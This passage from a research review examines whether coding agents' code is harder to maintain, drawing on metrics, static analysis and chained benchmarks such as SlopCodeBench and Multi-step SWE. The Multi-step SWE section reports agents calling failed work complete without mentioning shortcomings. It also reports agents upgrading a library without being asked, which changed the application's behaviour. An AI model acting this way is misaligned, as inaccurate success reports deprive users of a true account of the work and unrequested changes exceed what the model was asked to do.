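Only A exceeds the cutoff, so erosion is 160/200, or 0.8. The cutoff can make the measure change abruptly. If the agent splits A into two functions with complexities of 8 and 9, erosion falls to 0, although the program still has the same decision points.

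The second metric, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful or repeated:

verbosity = (lines that a rule flags or that duplicate other code) / (all lines)

The 137 rules match wasteful patterns that the researchers saw in agents' code or found in lists of bad practice. A line that is both flagged and duplicated counts once. If a 100-line program has 20 flagged lines and 15 duplicated ones, with 5 lines in both groups, its verbosity is 0.30.

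### How the agents' programs changed

None of the 15 agents passed every checkpoint of any single problem. GPT-5.5 had the best strict pass rate, 14.8% of checkpoints, and the best isolated rate, 28.1%. Opus 4.6 had the best core rate under the standard prompt, 67.3%. (The paper's text attributes this figure to Opus 4.5, but that model's rate in the results table is 57.7%.) The strict rates are low partly because an early mistake, if never fixed, makes the agent fail every later checkpoint too.

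Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7, though some increase is natural as a program gains features. Opus 4.7's work on a command-line tool called forge is a clearer example. At the first checkpoint, the tool's main function had 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and it used Python's standard library to read the user's options. By the eighth, it had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The agent had replaced the library call with a handwritten loop that handled each of seven options in its own near-identical pair of branches, without a shared helper.

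The growth in verbosity came mostly from copying. Structural duplication grew by 96%, while the density of rule violations grew by only 0.3%.

Orlanski and colleagues also tried two prompts on three GPT models. One listed bad habits to avoid, such as very long functions and needless checks, and the other told the agent to plan before coding. Both gave cleaner code from the start, but the code generally declined about as fast as without the prompts, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4 with the list of bad habits produced code that improved from start to finish. The strict pass rate fell by an average of 2.4 points with the list and 3.6 points with the planning prompt, and the two prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average.

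With newer models, the results have changed more for verbosity than for any other metric. The table combines results from the paper with the November 2026 leaderboard in *SlopCode Bench* by Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark.

| Code | Strict pass rate | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, standard prompt | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5, list of bad habits | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
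| Opus 5.5, medium effort | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Opus 5.5, extra-high effort | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Fable 5.1, extra-high effort | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Human repositories (average) | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

GPT-6 Astra's code is half as verbose as GPT-5.5's and less verbose than the average human repository. Yet the model passed only three more of the 196 checkpoints than GPT-5.5, and its code has higher erosion. Opus 5.5 wrote much cleaner code at the higher effort setting but passed slightly fewer checkpoints. If clean code made the next extension much easier, one would expect cleaner code to come with more passed checkpoints.

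### The comparison with human repositories

The human averages in the table come from 473 Python repositories, ranging from hobby projects to major frameworks. Across all agents in the paper, erosion averaged 0.68 and verbosity 0.44, or 2.0 and 2.3 times the human averages. A project's popularity made almost no difference. Agents' code also declined faster. Its erosion grew by 0.026 per checkpoint and its verbosity by 0.014, compared with 0.005 and 0.002 per sampled commit in human repositories.

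The levels are easier to interpret than the rates, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature, while a sampled commit may change one line, and many unsampled commits may lie between it and the next sample. Counting the histories that got worse gives a smaller contrast between agents and humans. Verbosity rose in 68% of the human repositories with enough data, compared with 75.5% for agents, and erosion rose in 53%, compared with 77%.

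Even the levels aren't directly comparable, because the agents' programs were a few checkpoints old, whereas the human repositories were projects that people had kept maintaining. Nobody gave human programmers the same 36 problems, so the comparison can't show how much cleaner their solutions would have been. A high score can also reflect a deliberate choice. Hugging Face's transformers library has a verbosity of 0.451, just above the agents' average, because its maintainers keep a separate implementation for each family of models, even when this duplicates code.

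### Static analysis of merged code

Merged code may differ from benchmark code because it has to satisfy a maintainer. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran SonarQube on 206 Python projects before and after each of 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. The fixes introduced 1,190 issues, but 84% of the fixes introduced none. A single pull request from the agent Cursor accounted for 233 issues, nearly a fifth of the total.

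About 89% of the issues were code smells, most often repeated text strings, overcomplicated functions and unused parameters. Only 48 were bugs, though SonarQube gave 41 of those its highest severity rating. Almost half of the bugs were calls with the wrong number of arguments, which would crash when run, like the undefined name in librealsense.

Agents that seemed to write worse code had mostly made larger changes. Once Cynthia and colleagues divided the number of issues by the lines changed, the differences between agents were no longer statistically significant. The study has no human comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have introduced fewer issues. SonarQube estimated that repairing all the issues would take about 145 hours, or 7 minutes per merged fix, but nobody measured the actual time. Liu and colleagues tracked how long such warnings stay in a project, but a warning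 can stay for years without causing a problem.

In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared AI code with human code. They searched public repositories for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and identified the functions and files that the comments referred to. They matched this code with human code of similar length from the same repository, written before the first sign of AI use there. Across 77 metrics, most differences were tiny, and some favoured the AI code. In the AI code, 14.29% of lines were duplicated, compared with 27.57% in the human code, and the analyser CodeQL gave 10.04 warnings per thousand lines, compared with 13.56. The two groups were about equal on high-risk warnings.

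These results conflict with the high duplication in SlopCodeBench, but the two studies looked at very different code. Mao and colleagues mostly found snippets from chat assistants, which a developer had chosen, perhaps edited, and then honestly labelled. In SlopCodeBench, agents wrote whole programs without human review.

The results after delivery matter more here. In the first week, the commits with AI code needed about as much further work as the human ones. After 30 and 90 days, they had received more changes, from more people, and were slightly more likely to have needed a fix. The metrics from the day of delivery did not predict this difference. It may be because Mao and colleagues took their human code from periods when a project's size was stable, but did not require this of the AI code. Code from busier periods would receive more changes whoever wrote it.

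### Does messy code make later edits fail?

*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) tested whether CodeHealth predicts how well AI edits turn out. The study used 5,000 short Python solutions to programming-contest problems, half healthy and half unhealthy. Language models had to refactor each one, that is, improve its design without changing its behaviour. If a test failed afterwards, the model had broken the code.

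All five medium-sized models broke unhealthy code more often than healthy code. Qwen, the most reliable of them, broke 19% of the healthy files and 28% of the unhealthy ones. For the strongest systems, which handled only 1,000 of the files, the differences were not statistically significant. Sonnet 4.5 broke 13% of healthy files and 16% of unhealthy ones, while Claude Code, an agent built on Sonnet, broke 4% and 5%. Claude Code mostly made safe changes such as renaming variables, which helps explain its low rates.

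The score was a weak predictor for individual files. The researchers trained simple models on CodeHealth, file length and a measure of how improbable the code was under the language model. Given one broken file and one intact file, these models ranked the broken one as riskier only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. CodeHealth contributed more than length, but the sample contained only files of 60 to 120 lines, which limited how much length could contribute.

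Borg and Tornhill work for CodeScene, which used the study to market its products. CodeScene (2026) announced in a press release that AI assistants increase defect risk by "at least 30 percent" in unhealthy code. In the study, the increase ranged from 17% to 44% for the five medium-sized models and was below 30% for two of them. The strongest systems showed no significant increase. The study also measured broken refactorings of contest solutions, which are very different from defects in a company's software.

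Unhealthy files may differ from healthy ones in other ways, such as solving harder problems. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* by making two versions of each of six repositories. Agents either added code smells to a clean repository or removed them from a messy one, and the tests confirmed that the program's behavior had not changed. In one pair, the clean version had 94 SonarQube issues and the messy version had 2,825. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, with no indication that another version existed.

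The agent passed an average of 91.3% of the hidden tests on clean code and 92.1% on messy code. Both authors work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube and presumably did not hope for this result. The tasks may have been too easy to show a difference, though, since the average was above 90% on both.

On clean code, the agent read 7% fewer tokens and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often. These reductions came mainly from tasks that involved several modules. In one repository, the cleanup had replaced two functions of several hundred lines with small named helpers, and a task there needed 35% less reading because the agent could search for the right helper by name. Another cleanup added helpers around a complicated function but left its core unchanged, and the agent read 8% more. Overall, clean code reduced reading in 16 of the 27 tasks designed to show an effect. Chance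 alone would produce a result at least that favourable about one time in five, so the average reduction in reading is rather uncertain.

### Metrics and program length

Larger programs have more defects and take longer to change, and most metrics tend to rise with size. A metric can therefore appear to predict trouble when it only reflects the amount of code. *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java* (2022) describes a long dispute over this, in which one side holds that complexity metrics add nothing once size is known.

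The usual test is a partial correlation, which measures how a metric and an outcome vary together once size is held constant. If m is the metric, c the later cost and s the size, it is

r(m, c given s) = [r(m,c) − r(m,s) × r(c,s)] / √[(1 − r(m,s)²) × (1 − r(c,s)²)]

Suppose a complexity metric has a correlation of 0.4 with later defects and 0.8 with code size, and size has a correlation of 0.5 with defects. The numerator of the metric's partial correlation with defects, controlling for size, is 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0, so the metric adds nothing to a prediction based on size. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) calls controlling for size the gold standard for validating a metric, and cites earlier work in which most of a popular set of metrics for object-oriented code failed this test.

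SlopCodeBench is a good place to test the warnings, because every checkpoint has a next one. Orlanski and colleagues report how several metrics correlate with the pass rate and the cost at the following checkpoint:

| Metric | Next pass rate | Next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Structural erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Share of duplicated code | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| Rule violations per line | −0.052 | 0.151 |
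| Highest complexity of any function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion has practically no relation to whether the next extension works. None of the nine versions of the erosion formula tested, with different cutoffs and weights for length, did much better. Erosion correlates weakly with cost, but program size could account for all of that correlation. By the formula above, that would require a correlation of only 0.33 between erosion and program length. A plain line count predicted both outcomes better than any other metric in the table.

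This test covers only one step ahead, in programs with at most eight checkpoints. Poor structure might take longer to cause trouble, or might slow human maintainers more than agents. The line count is probably also predictive partly because of timing, since programs grow and costs rise as a run goes on. Still, the result agrees with paired experiments in which such metrics did not explain failures on the next task.

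### What a valid surrogate would have to show

A researcher could test whether a metric meets Prentice's criterion by scoring merged changes on the day of delivery, following them for a year or more, and fitting a Cox model such as

λ(t) = λ₀(t) × exp(β₁ × agent + β₂ × score + β₃ × log(size))

where "agent" is 1 for an agent's change and 0 for a human's. For the metric to be a valid surrogate, β₂ must differ from zero, so that the score predicts failures beyond what size already predicts. β₁ must also be close to zero, with a narrow margin of error, so that knowing who wrote the change adds nothing to the forecast. The findings of Mao and colleagues are a bad sign for β₁, since the AI code had similar or better scores but needed more work later.

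The data for such a test exist. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) combines static analysis of 1.35 million added lines with a 90-day record of 26,283 merged pull requests, written by five agents and by people working in the same repositories. Technical debt can take longer than that to cause problems, but 90 days would be enough to rule out a metric that fails to predict even the early fixes.

The prompts in SlopCodeBench are a small test of what happens when somebody deliberately improves a code metric. A prompt listing bad habits more than halved GPT-5.5's erosion score, but the strict pass rate fell from 14.8% to 9.2% and the cost per checkpoint rose by 11%. The long list may have distracted the agent from the task, which could have hidden a benefit from the better structure. Even so, the agent did not extend its code more successfully, as lower erosion is supposed to predict it would.

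Agents can raise CodeHealth scores just as easily. Borg reports that Claude Code, when refactoring files without access to the score, removed every code smell from 5.7% of them. With the score as an explicit target, it did so in 52%, and it still passed the tests about 95% of the time. This makes the metric practical for tidying code. To find out whether higher scores also mean less trouble later, a researcher would have to track the files that reached a perfect 10 and check whether they need fewer fixes, or less work per change, than similar files the agent left alone.

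## Benchmarks in which agents keep building on their own code

Chained benchmarks make an agent keep building on its own code, which is the most direct way to find out whether that code supports further work. Their horizon is measured in later changes instead of days, so researchers don't have to wait months for results.

### How a chained benchmark works

Other chained benchmarks follow roughly the same procedure as SlopCodeBench. The agent starts each new task from the repository it left behind, including any faults. The grader then runs hidden tests for the new instruction and usually reruns the earlier tests, except those the new instruction makes obsolete. Some benchmarks start the chain from an existing project instead of an empty folder.

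*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) uses the programming language Lua for one of its chains. The agent first writes a Java program that runs Lua 5.1 code, then updates it for each later version up to 5.5. Lua 5.3 introduced a separate type for whole numbers, which changed the results of some calculations. An agent whose program assumes a single number type has to find and revise every place that depends on this assumption, without breaking anything that Lua 5.3 left unchanged.

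A single long task scored once is a different test from a chain of tasks, even if the total amount of work is the same. In *SWE-EVO* (2025), a task can combine several pull requests, and the grader checks the result with tests of the new behaviour and an average of 793 regression tests. The agent knows all the requirements before it starts, so it can design for them, and it can break something and repair it before anyone checks. In a chain, the agent has to choose a design before it knows what comes next, as developers usually do. Researchers also get a score at every step, so they can see when a failure first appeared.

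### Multi-step SWE

Zeng and colleagues published their benchmark in November 2026. It has 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps each, 574 steps in total, and the agent has two to four hours for each step. In 20 tasks, the agent writes a program and updates it through successive versions of a standard, such as Lua. Another 18 follow the release history of a real project, such as a client for the Tor anonymity network. In 13 migration tasks, the agent moves an old application to newer versions of its underlying software without changing what the application does. The remaining 18 are optimisation tasks, in which the agent speeds up a library one part at a time without changing its output.

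The tests come from independent sources where possible, such as the official Lua test suites. An agent passes a step only if it passes every check, and most steps include checks of earlier behaviour. The chain continues after a failed step, so the agent can still repair its earlier work. Nine models attempted every task four times:

| Model | Steps passed | Task runs completed | Tasks completed at least once |
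|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8% | 18.5% | 31.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.1% | 17.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.1% | 10.1% | 27.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37.7% | 10.1% | 21.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.7% | 6.9% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35.8% | 6.5% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 24.4% | 4.0% | 8.7% |
| MiMo 2.6 Pro | 22.1% | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 13.9% | 1.4% | 2.9% |

A run counts as completed if the agent passed every step. On 38 of the 69 tasks, including 16 of the 20 version upgrades, no model completed a run.

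Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of steps but completed 18.5% of runs. A large gap is inevitable when a run has to pass every step, so it does not by itself show that the agent's code got worse. If each step of an eight-step task had an independent 56.8% chance of success, the agent would complete about 1% of its runs. The actual rate is much higher because passes and failures cluster. Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a pass and 14.1% of those that followed a failure.

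Passes and failures may cluster because faulty code is hard to build on and because, as in SlopCodeBench, an unrepaired fault can fail the next step automatically. Differences in difficulty between tasks could produce nearly the same clustering. Suppose that half of the runs are on manageable tasks, where the agent passes 70% of steps regardless of what happened before, and half are on tasks where it never passes a step. Out of 100 steps, the agent passes 35, about the same share as in the real data. All 35 are in manageable tasks, so a pass follows 70% of passes. Only 15 of the 65 failures are in manageable tasks, so a pass follows just 16% of failures (0.7 × 15/65). Both percentages are very close to the real figures, even though no step in this example depends on the code from the step before.

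In the optimisation tasks, the agent's code had to be faster than a reference solution to pass. In 88.2% of the failed optimisation steps, the code produced the correct output but was not fast enough.

### Why agents' own tests miss their mistakes

Agents rarely failed because they ran out of time. Only 12% of failed steps ended within five minutes of the time limit. To find out why agents stopped, Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 classify 2,157 final reports without being told which model wrote them or whether the step had passed. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no shortcomings. In another 26%, it named specific problems but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. It gave lack of time as a reason in 3% and left no final report in 19%.

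A user therefore learns very little from an unqualified report of success. Of the steps with such a report, 57% had failed, compared with 65% of all steps. Claude Opus 5.5's reports were more informative, since it had failed 26% of the steps it reported as complete and 43% of its steps overall. Grok 4.7's reports were almost worthless, since it had failed 82% of the steps it reported as complete and 86% overall.

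The agents had usually tested their work before they stopped. But an agent that writes its own test has to work out what the program should output. If it misread the specification, it will probably make the same mistake in the code and in the expected output, so the test will pass. Writing more tests this way doesn't help, because the agent bases them all on the same misreading.

In one run, Qwen 3.8 Max was building a mail server and had the official specification in its workspace. The specification gives the order of arguments for the command that moves messages between folders, but the agent wrote a test with the arguments in the wrong order, then changed its code to match the test.

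Tests supplied with the task can help an agent correct a misreading, but only if they cover the relevant behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program for laying out web pages that passed every public test but gave the wrong size to "floats", which are elements that text flows around. Only 2 public tests covered the layout of floats, compared with 22 hidden tests.

Successful runs mostly differed from failed runs of the same steps in where the agent got the expected answers it checked its work against. On a task to implement TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, Claude Opus 5.5 built an independent test suite from packages on the machine and fixed the bugs it exposed. Gemini 4 Argon tested its implementation only against one existing TLS program, and failed. On a migration task, two agents upgraded a library without being asked, which changed how the application handled two web requests.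 One agent noticed the change when it compared the result with the original application, and undid the upgrade, but GPT-6 Astra didn't notice. These are individual cases, so they don't show how common each kind of mistake is.

### SWE-CI and EvoScore

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how an agent's code changes over many rounds of work towards one fixed target. Each of the 100 tasks starts from an old version of a real Python project, and the target is a version that is on average 233 days and 71 commits later. An "architect" agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements. A "programmer" agent then changes the code without running any tests. The grader runs the tests, and the architect writes new requirements based on what still fails. This cycle runs for up to 20 rounds.

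The score for each round is the normalised change, which measures how much of the gap between the old version and the target the agent has closed. If n is the number of tests that the agent's code passes, n₀ the number that the old version passes and n* the number that the target passes, then

a = (n − n₀) / (n* − n₀) if n is at least n₀

a = (n − n₀) / n₀ if n is below n₀

A value of 1 means that the agent has reached the target, and −1 means that it has broken everything that used to work. EvoScore is a weighted average over N rounds:

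EvoScore = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺa_N) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

With γ = 1, all rounds count equally. With γ = 2, each round counts twice as much as the one before.

Suppose that the old version passes 60 tests and the target passes 100, so that every 10 extra tests are worth 0.25:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | EvoScore, γ = 1 | EvoScore, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90 tests (0.75) | 90 tests (0.75) | 80 tests (0.50) | 0.67 | 0.61 |
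| Agent B | 70 tests (0.25) | 90 tests (0.75) | 100 tests (1.00) | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Chen and colleagues interpret a pattern like B's as a sign of maintainable code, because B kept making progress while A began to break things. B's early work may have made the later changes easier, but B may also have just started slowly and caught up. EvoScore cannot distinguish these cases because it measures whether the agent made progress, which depends as much on the agent's skill as on the state of its code.

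The researchers tested 20 models from eight providers. Claude Opus models had the highest scores, and newer models scored higher than older ones from the same provider. Most models avoided regressions from start to finish in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two Claude Opus models did so in more than half.

For 12 of the 20 models, regressions became more frequent in later rounds, only slightly more than the 10 expected by chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents meet the easy requirements first and then resort to trial and error on the hard ones. If so, regressions could become more frequent even if the code stayed as easy to change as it was at the start.

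### Three ways to score the same chain

An agent's score on a chained benchmark depends heavily on the scoring rule. Isolated scoring, as in SlopCodeBench, leaves out the tests from earlier steps, while strict scoring includes them. Cumulative scoring gives credit for a step only if the agent has earned a strict pass on it and every earlier step.

Suppose an agent adds the feature requested in step 2 but breaks one from step 1. It fixes the broken feature in step 4, then fails to add the feature requested in step 5.

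| Step | New tests | Earlier tests | Isolated | Strict | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | pass | fail | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | pass | fail | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | pass | pass | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | fail | pass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | | 80% | 40% | 20% |

The isolated score shows whether the agent can still add features, the strict score shows how often the whole program works, and the cumulative score measures how long the agent lasts before its first failure.

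A cumulative score, such as the share of runs with no failure so far, can only stay level or fall as a run goes on. In Multi-step SWE, that share fell from 34.9% in the first fifth of the steps to 9.0% in the last fifth. The share of steps passed fell much less, from 40.7% to 27.8%.

Benchmarks also differ in how they count regressions. *SWE-CHAIN* (2026) has 155 upgrades of nine Python packages. The agent works from one release to the next, starting a new session for each upgrade. The grader runs each test on the agent's previous version and on its current one. A test unrelated to the upgrade counts as a regression if it passes on the previous version and fails on the current one. If it fails on both, it is an inherited test failure and doesn't affect the score. In the table's example, the broken feature would count once, in step 2.

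Claude Opus 4.7 did best among the nine combinations of model and agent software tested in *SWE-CHAIN*. It passed 60.8% of the tests for new behaviour and broke about one old test for every four new ones it passed. Small faults can change these counts a lot, because one bad import can make many tests fail. Giving agents one chance to fix such errors raised average precision from 54.0% to 65.4%. Precision here is the number of new tests passed divided by the sum of new tests passed and old tests broken.

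*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses cumulative scoring for its main result. It tested 13 agents on 26 tasks with 227 rounds in total. It ends a run at the first failure and assigns each failed round one main cause, so it records at most one regression per run, however many features broke. Most failures were missed requirements. Among the strongest agents, regressions caused 18.2% of failures in the later rounds, while weaker agents often failed before they had built much that could break.

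### Why later steps fail more often

A falling pass rate does not prove that the code became harder to change, because the later steps may be harder themselves. In one Multi-step SWE task, the agent writes a program that processes transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, then updates it through 13 changes to the network's rules. Nine models made four attempts each, for a total of 36 runs. Between 13 and 16 runs passed each of the first seven steps, 10 to 12 passed each of the next four, and only 3 to 6 passed each of the last three. These last steps introduced difficult new cryptography, which could explain the drop even if the code had not become harder to change. Three of the runs that passed the final step had failed the one before, so failure at one step did not always cause failure at the next.

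Scoring rules can produce a decline even when all steps are equally hard. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of passing every round, regardless of what it did before, and a run ends at the first failure. It earns credit for round 1 in 80% of runs, for round 5 in 33% and for round 8 in 17%. Shen and colleagues report a similar decline, from 46.7% in round 1 to 21.3% in round 5 and 7.7% in round 10, even though they gave credit for a round if any of four attempts passed it. The longest chains are also different tasks from the short ones, which makes the cause of the decline harder to identify.

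### Starting each step from reference code

To check whether later steps are harder, a researcher can give the agent the same step starting from a correct reference solution to all the earlier steps. The instruction and the tests stay the same, so any difference in results must come from what the agent carried over from its earlier work or from the scoring rule.

Shen and colleagues ran this comparison. When models started from reference code, the average pass rate stayed between 52% and 57% from round 3 to round 8, so these rounds were not getting noticeably harder. The ranking of models also changed with the starting code. Claude Opus 4.6 did best from reference code, with 78.9%, but came third on its own code, with 44.0%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.7% from reference code and 54.0% on its own code.

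Agents also passed 57.0% of the failed rounds when they started from reference code. But the failed rounds appear to include rounds the agent never attempted because its run had already ended. An agent would pass many of these from reference code simply because they were not especially hard, so it would be wrong to conclude that the agents' own code caused 57% of the failures.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap. It divided the history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of work such as a new feature. Agents can start a milestone once they have submitted the ones it depends on. The paper tested twelve models, the newest being Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Frontier models scored above 80% when they did each milestone separately, starting from reference code, but when agents built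 on their own code the best score was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. No model fully completed more than 13.37% of the milestones.

The drop is partly due to how the score treats regressions. Recall is the share of tests for new behaviour that the agent passes. If the agent makes F of these tests pass and breaks B old ones, then

precision = (F + 1) / (F + B + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

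An average milestone has about 17 tests for new behaviour and 6,218 for old behaviour. An agent that passes all 17 new tests but breaks 100 of the old ones (1.6%) has a recall of 100%, a precision of 18/118 = 15%, and a score of 26%. The list of old tests seems to come from the reference code rather than from the agent's previous version. If so, an unrepaired regression also lowers the score at every later milestone, unlike in *SWE-CHAIN*.

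Deng and colleagues found that agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate while broken behaviour accumulated. This is good evidence that agents leave regressions unrepaired, but weaker evidence that their code became hard to extend, because they continued to extend it.

Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Isolated Tasks*, compared three ways of giving an agent the same work. Their dataset, SWE-STEPS, has 168 chains of 3 to 11 real pull requests from six Python projects. The agent did each pull request separately from human-written code, or did them in order on its own code, or received all the requirements in one document. On a subset of 80 pull requests, the success rates were:

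| Model | Separately | In a chain | From one document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.25% | 43.75% | 45.00% |
| GPT 5.2 Chat | 56.25% | 48.75% | 37.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.75% | 43.75% | 38.75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.25% | 31.25% | 27.50% |
| GPT 5.1 Codex Mini | 43.75% | 32.50% | 37.50% |

The researchers conclude that testing pull requests separately overstates success by up to 20 percentage points. The gap varied widely and was only six pull requests for GPT 5.2 Chat. Knowing all the requirements in advance did not reliably help.

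Part of the gap comes from the agent's earlier conversation rather than its code. In the chain, the agent kept that conversation along with its earlier changes, and the conversation sometimes confused it. Shastry and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro classify 45 failures by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in 20 of them the agent had worked on an earlier request. In one case, the agent had to fix a bug in how the pandas data library handles nested records. It saw test output from the first request in the chain, mistook that request for the current task, and implemented the old feature again, leaving the bug unfixed.

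With Aider, a simpler coding tool, the researchers also tried clearing the conversation after each pull request. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 21.4% of the tests for new behaviour when it kept the conversation, 37.8% when the conversation was cleared, and 38.5% when it did each pull request separately, so clearing the conversation removed almost the entire gap. These averages are somewhat uncertain, because the paper lists the same results for individual projects in these runs as in a different experiment. Still, they suggest that a benchmark meant to measure the effect of inherited code should start a new session at each step.

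The same study used SonarQube to compare the agents' code with the human developers' code as the chains progressed. In three projects, complexity and estimated technical debt generally grew faster in the agents' code. In the other three, the agents' figures often stayed flat or fluctuated, which the researchers attribute to agents failing to write the code the task needed. An agent that leaves out needed code can therefore look better on these metrics.

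Nobody has published a comparison with reference code for the models in Multi-step SWE, and Zeng and colleagues list it as future work. Such a comparison would not by itself show whether agents' working code is harder to change, because the reference code has passed its tests while the agent's code often contains known faults, which alone could explain a lower score. To find out, researchers need to set the same next task on agent code and human code that both pass the current tests.

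## Testing the same next task on agent code and on human code

Researchers can test whether agents' code is harder to change by giving an agent the same follow-on task twice, once on code an agent wrote and once on code people wrote for the same purpose. The instruction, the agent doing the follow-on task and the hidden tests stay the same, so if the agent succeeds less often on the agent-written code, the difference comes from that code or from chance. Three studies published in 2026 made this comparison, and their results differ for agent code that passes its tests.

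### The mean paired difference

The follow-on task turns maintainability into something a researcher can count, without anyone having to agree on what clean code looks like. For each task i, let aᵢ be 1 if the agent solves it starting from agent code and 0 if it does not, and let hᵢ be the same for human code. The quantity to estimate is the mean paired difference over n tasks:

Δ = (1/n) × sum of (aᵢ − hᵢ)

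A task with the same outcome on both sides adds zero. If the agent solves A tasks only from agent code and H tasks only from human code, then

Δ = (A − H) / n

Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks from both starting points, 30 from neither, 12 only from human code and 8 only from agent code. Then Δ is (8 − 12)/100, or −4 percentage points.

One such pair means very little, because an agent that tries the same task twice from identical code may succeed once and fail once. This kind of luck is equally likely to favour either side, so it makes Δ less precise but doesn't bias it. If the pairs are independent, the standard error is

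√(A + H − (A − H)²/n) / n

In the example, this is about 4.5 points, which is larger than the difference. Researchers need a thousand pairs or more to measure a gap of a few points.

Δ's meaning also depends on which agent code researchers test. If they use all of the agent's final code, Δ includes the effects of the agent's mistakes. If they keep only code that passes its tests, Δ comes closer to measuring maintainability, because both the agent and human versions at least appear to work.

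### An early version with synthetic changes

*MaintainCoder* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2025) used artificial follow-on tasks. The researchers took short Python problems from five benchmarks and created changed versions that asked for an extra function, a different interface, a new data structure or better error handling. Each system under test solved the original problem, and one fixed model, such as GPT-4o-mini, then adapted the solution to the changed problem. The researchers measured how often the adaptation succeeded within five attempts and how much of the code had to change.

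MaintainCoder is their own system, a team of agents that designs a program before writing it. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the original solutions to problems of mixed difficulty, the changed program was correct 35.5% of the time if the model had worked alone and 50.5% if it had worked within MaintainCoder. With DeepSeek-V3 the improvement was much smaller, from 59.5% to 62.5%.

The share of lines that changed fell from 140% to 29.4% with GPT-4o-mini because MaintainCoder's programs were longer to begin with. The average number of changed lines rose slightly, from 17 to 19.

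The study has no human-written solutions for comparison. It also seems to mix maintainability with correctness, since MaintainCoder's original solutions were correct more often, and a model that starts from an incorrect solution has more to fix.

### CodeThread

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, compared agent code with human code by adding an earlier step to issue-fixing tasks from SWE-bench and similar benchmarks. The method, called CodeThread, works as follows:

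1. The researchers delete the bodies of the functions the task targets, leaving only their names and arguments.
2. A language model that can see the deleted code writes a description of what each function should do. For one function in the astronomy library astropy, the description lists the arguments, the errors to raise, the edge cases and four implementation steps.
3. An agent writes the functions again from this description.
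4. The agent's version stays in the study only if it passes all the tests of existing behaviour and still fails all the tests for the original issue.
5. An agent then tries to resolve the original issue, once on the agent's version and once on the original human code.

The condition in step 4 keeps the two versions comparable. If the agent's version did not contain the bug that the issue reports, there would be nothing in it to fix.

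The pool contained 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, covering 78 repositories and ten programming languages. Four models each attempted tasks once starting from agent code and once starting from human code. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, when a model started from agent code instead of human code. It covers only tasks that all four models could attempt, and the task counts are calculated from the published percentages.

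| Benchmark | Shared tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Some of the largest differences come from only one or two tasks. Each of the 16 FeatBench tasks moves the result by 6.25 points, so Claude's gain there amounts to one task and GPT-5's loss to two. Every difference in the Multilingual row also comes from a single task. GLM's drop of 13.1 points on SWE-bench Pro is much more reliable, because it reflects 34 fewer solved tasks.

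Four of the 16 comparisons in the full results show no loss. However, *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, a short abstract about what appears to be the same experiment, described the losses as consistent.

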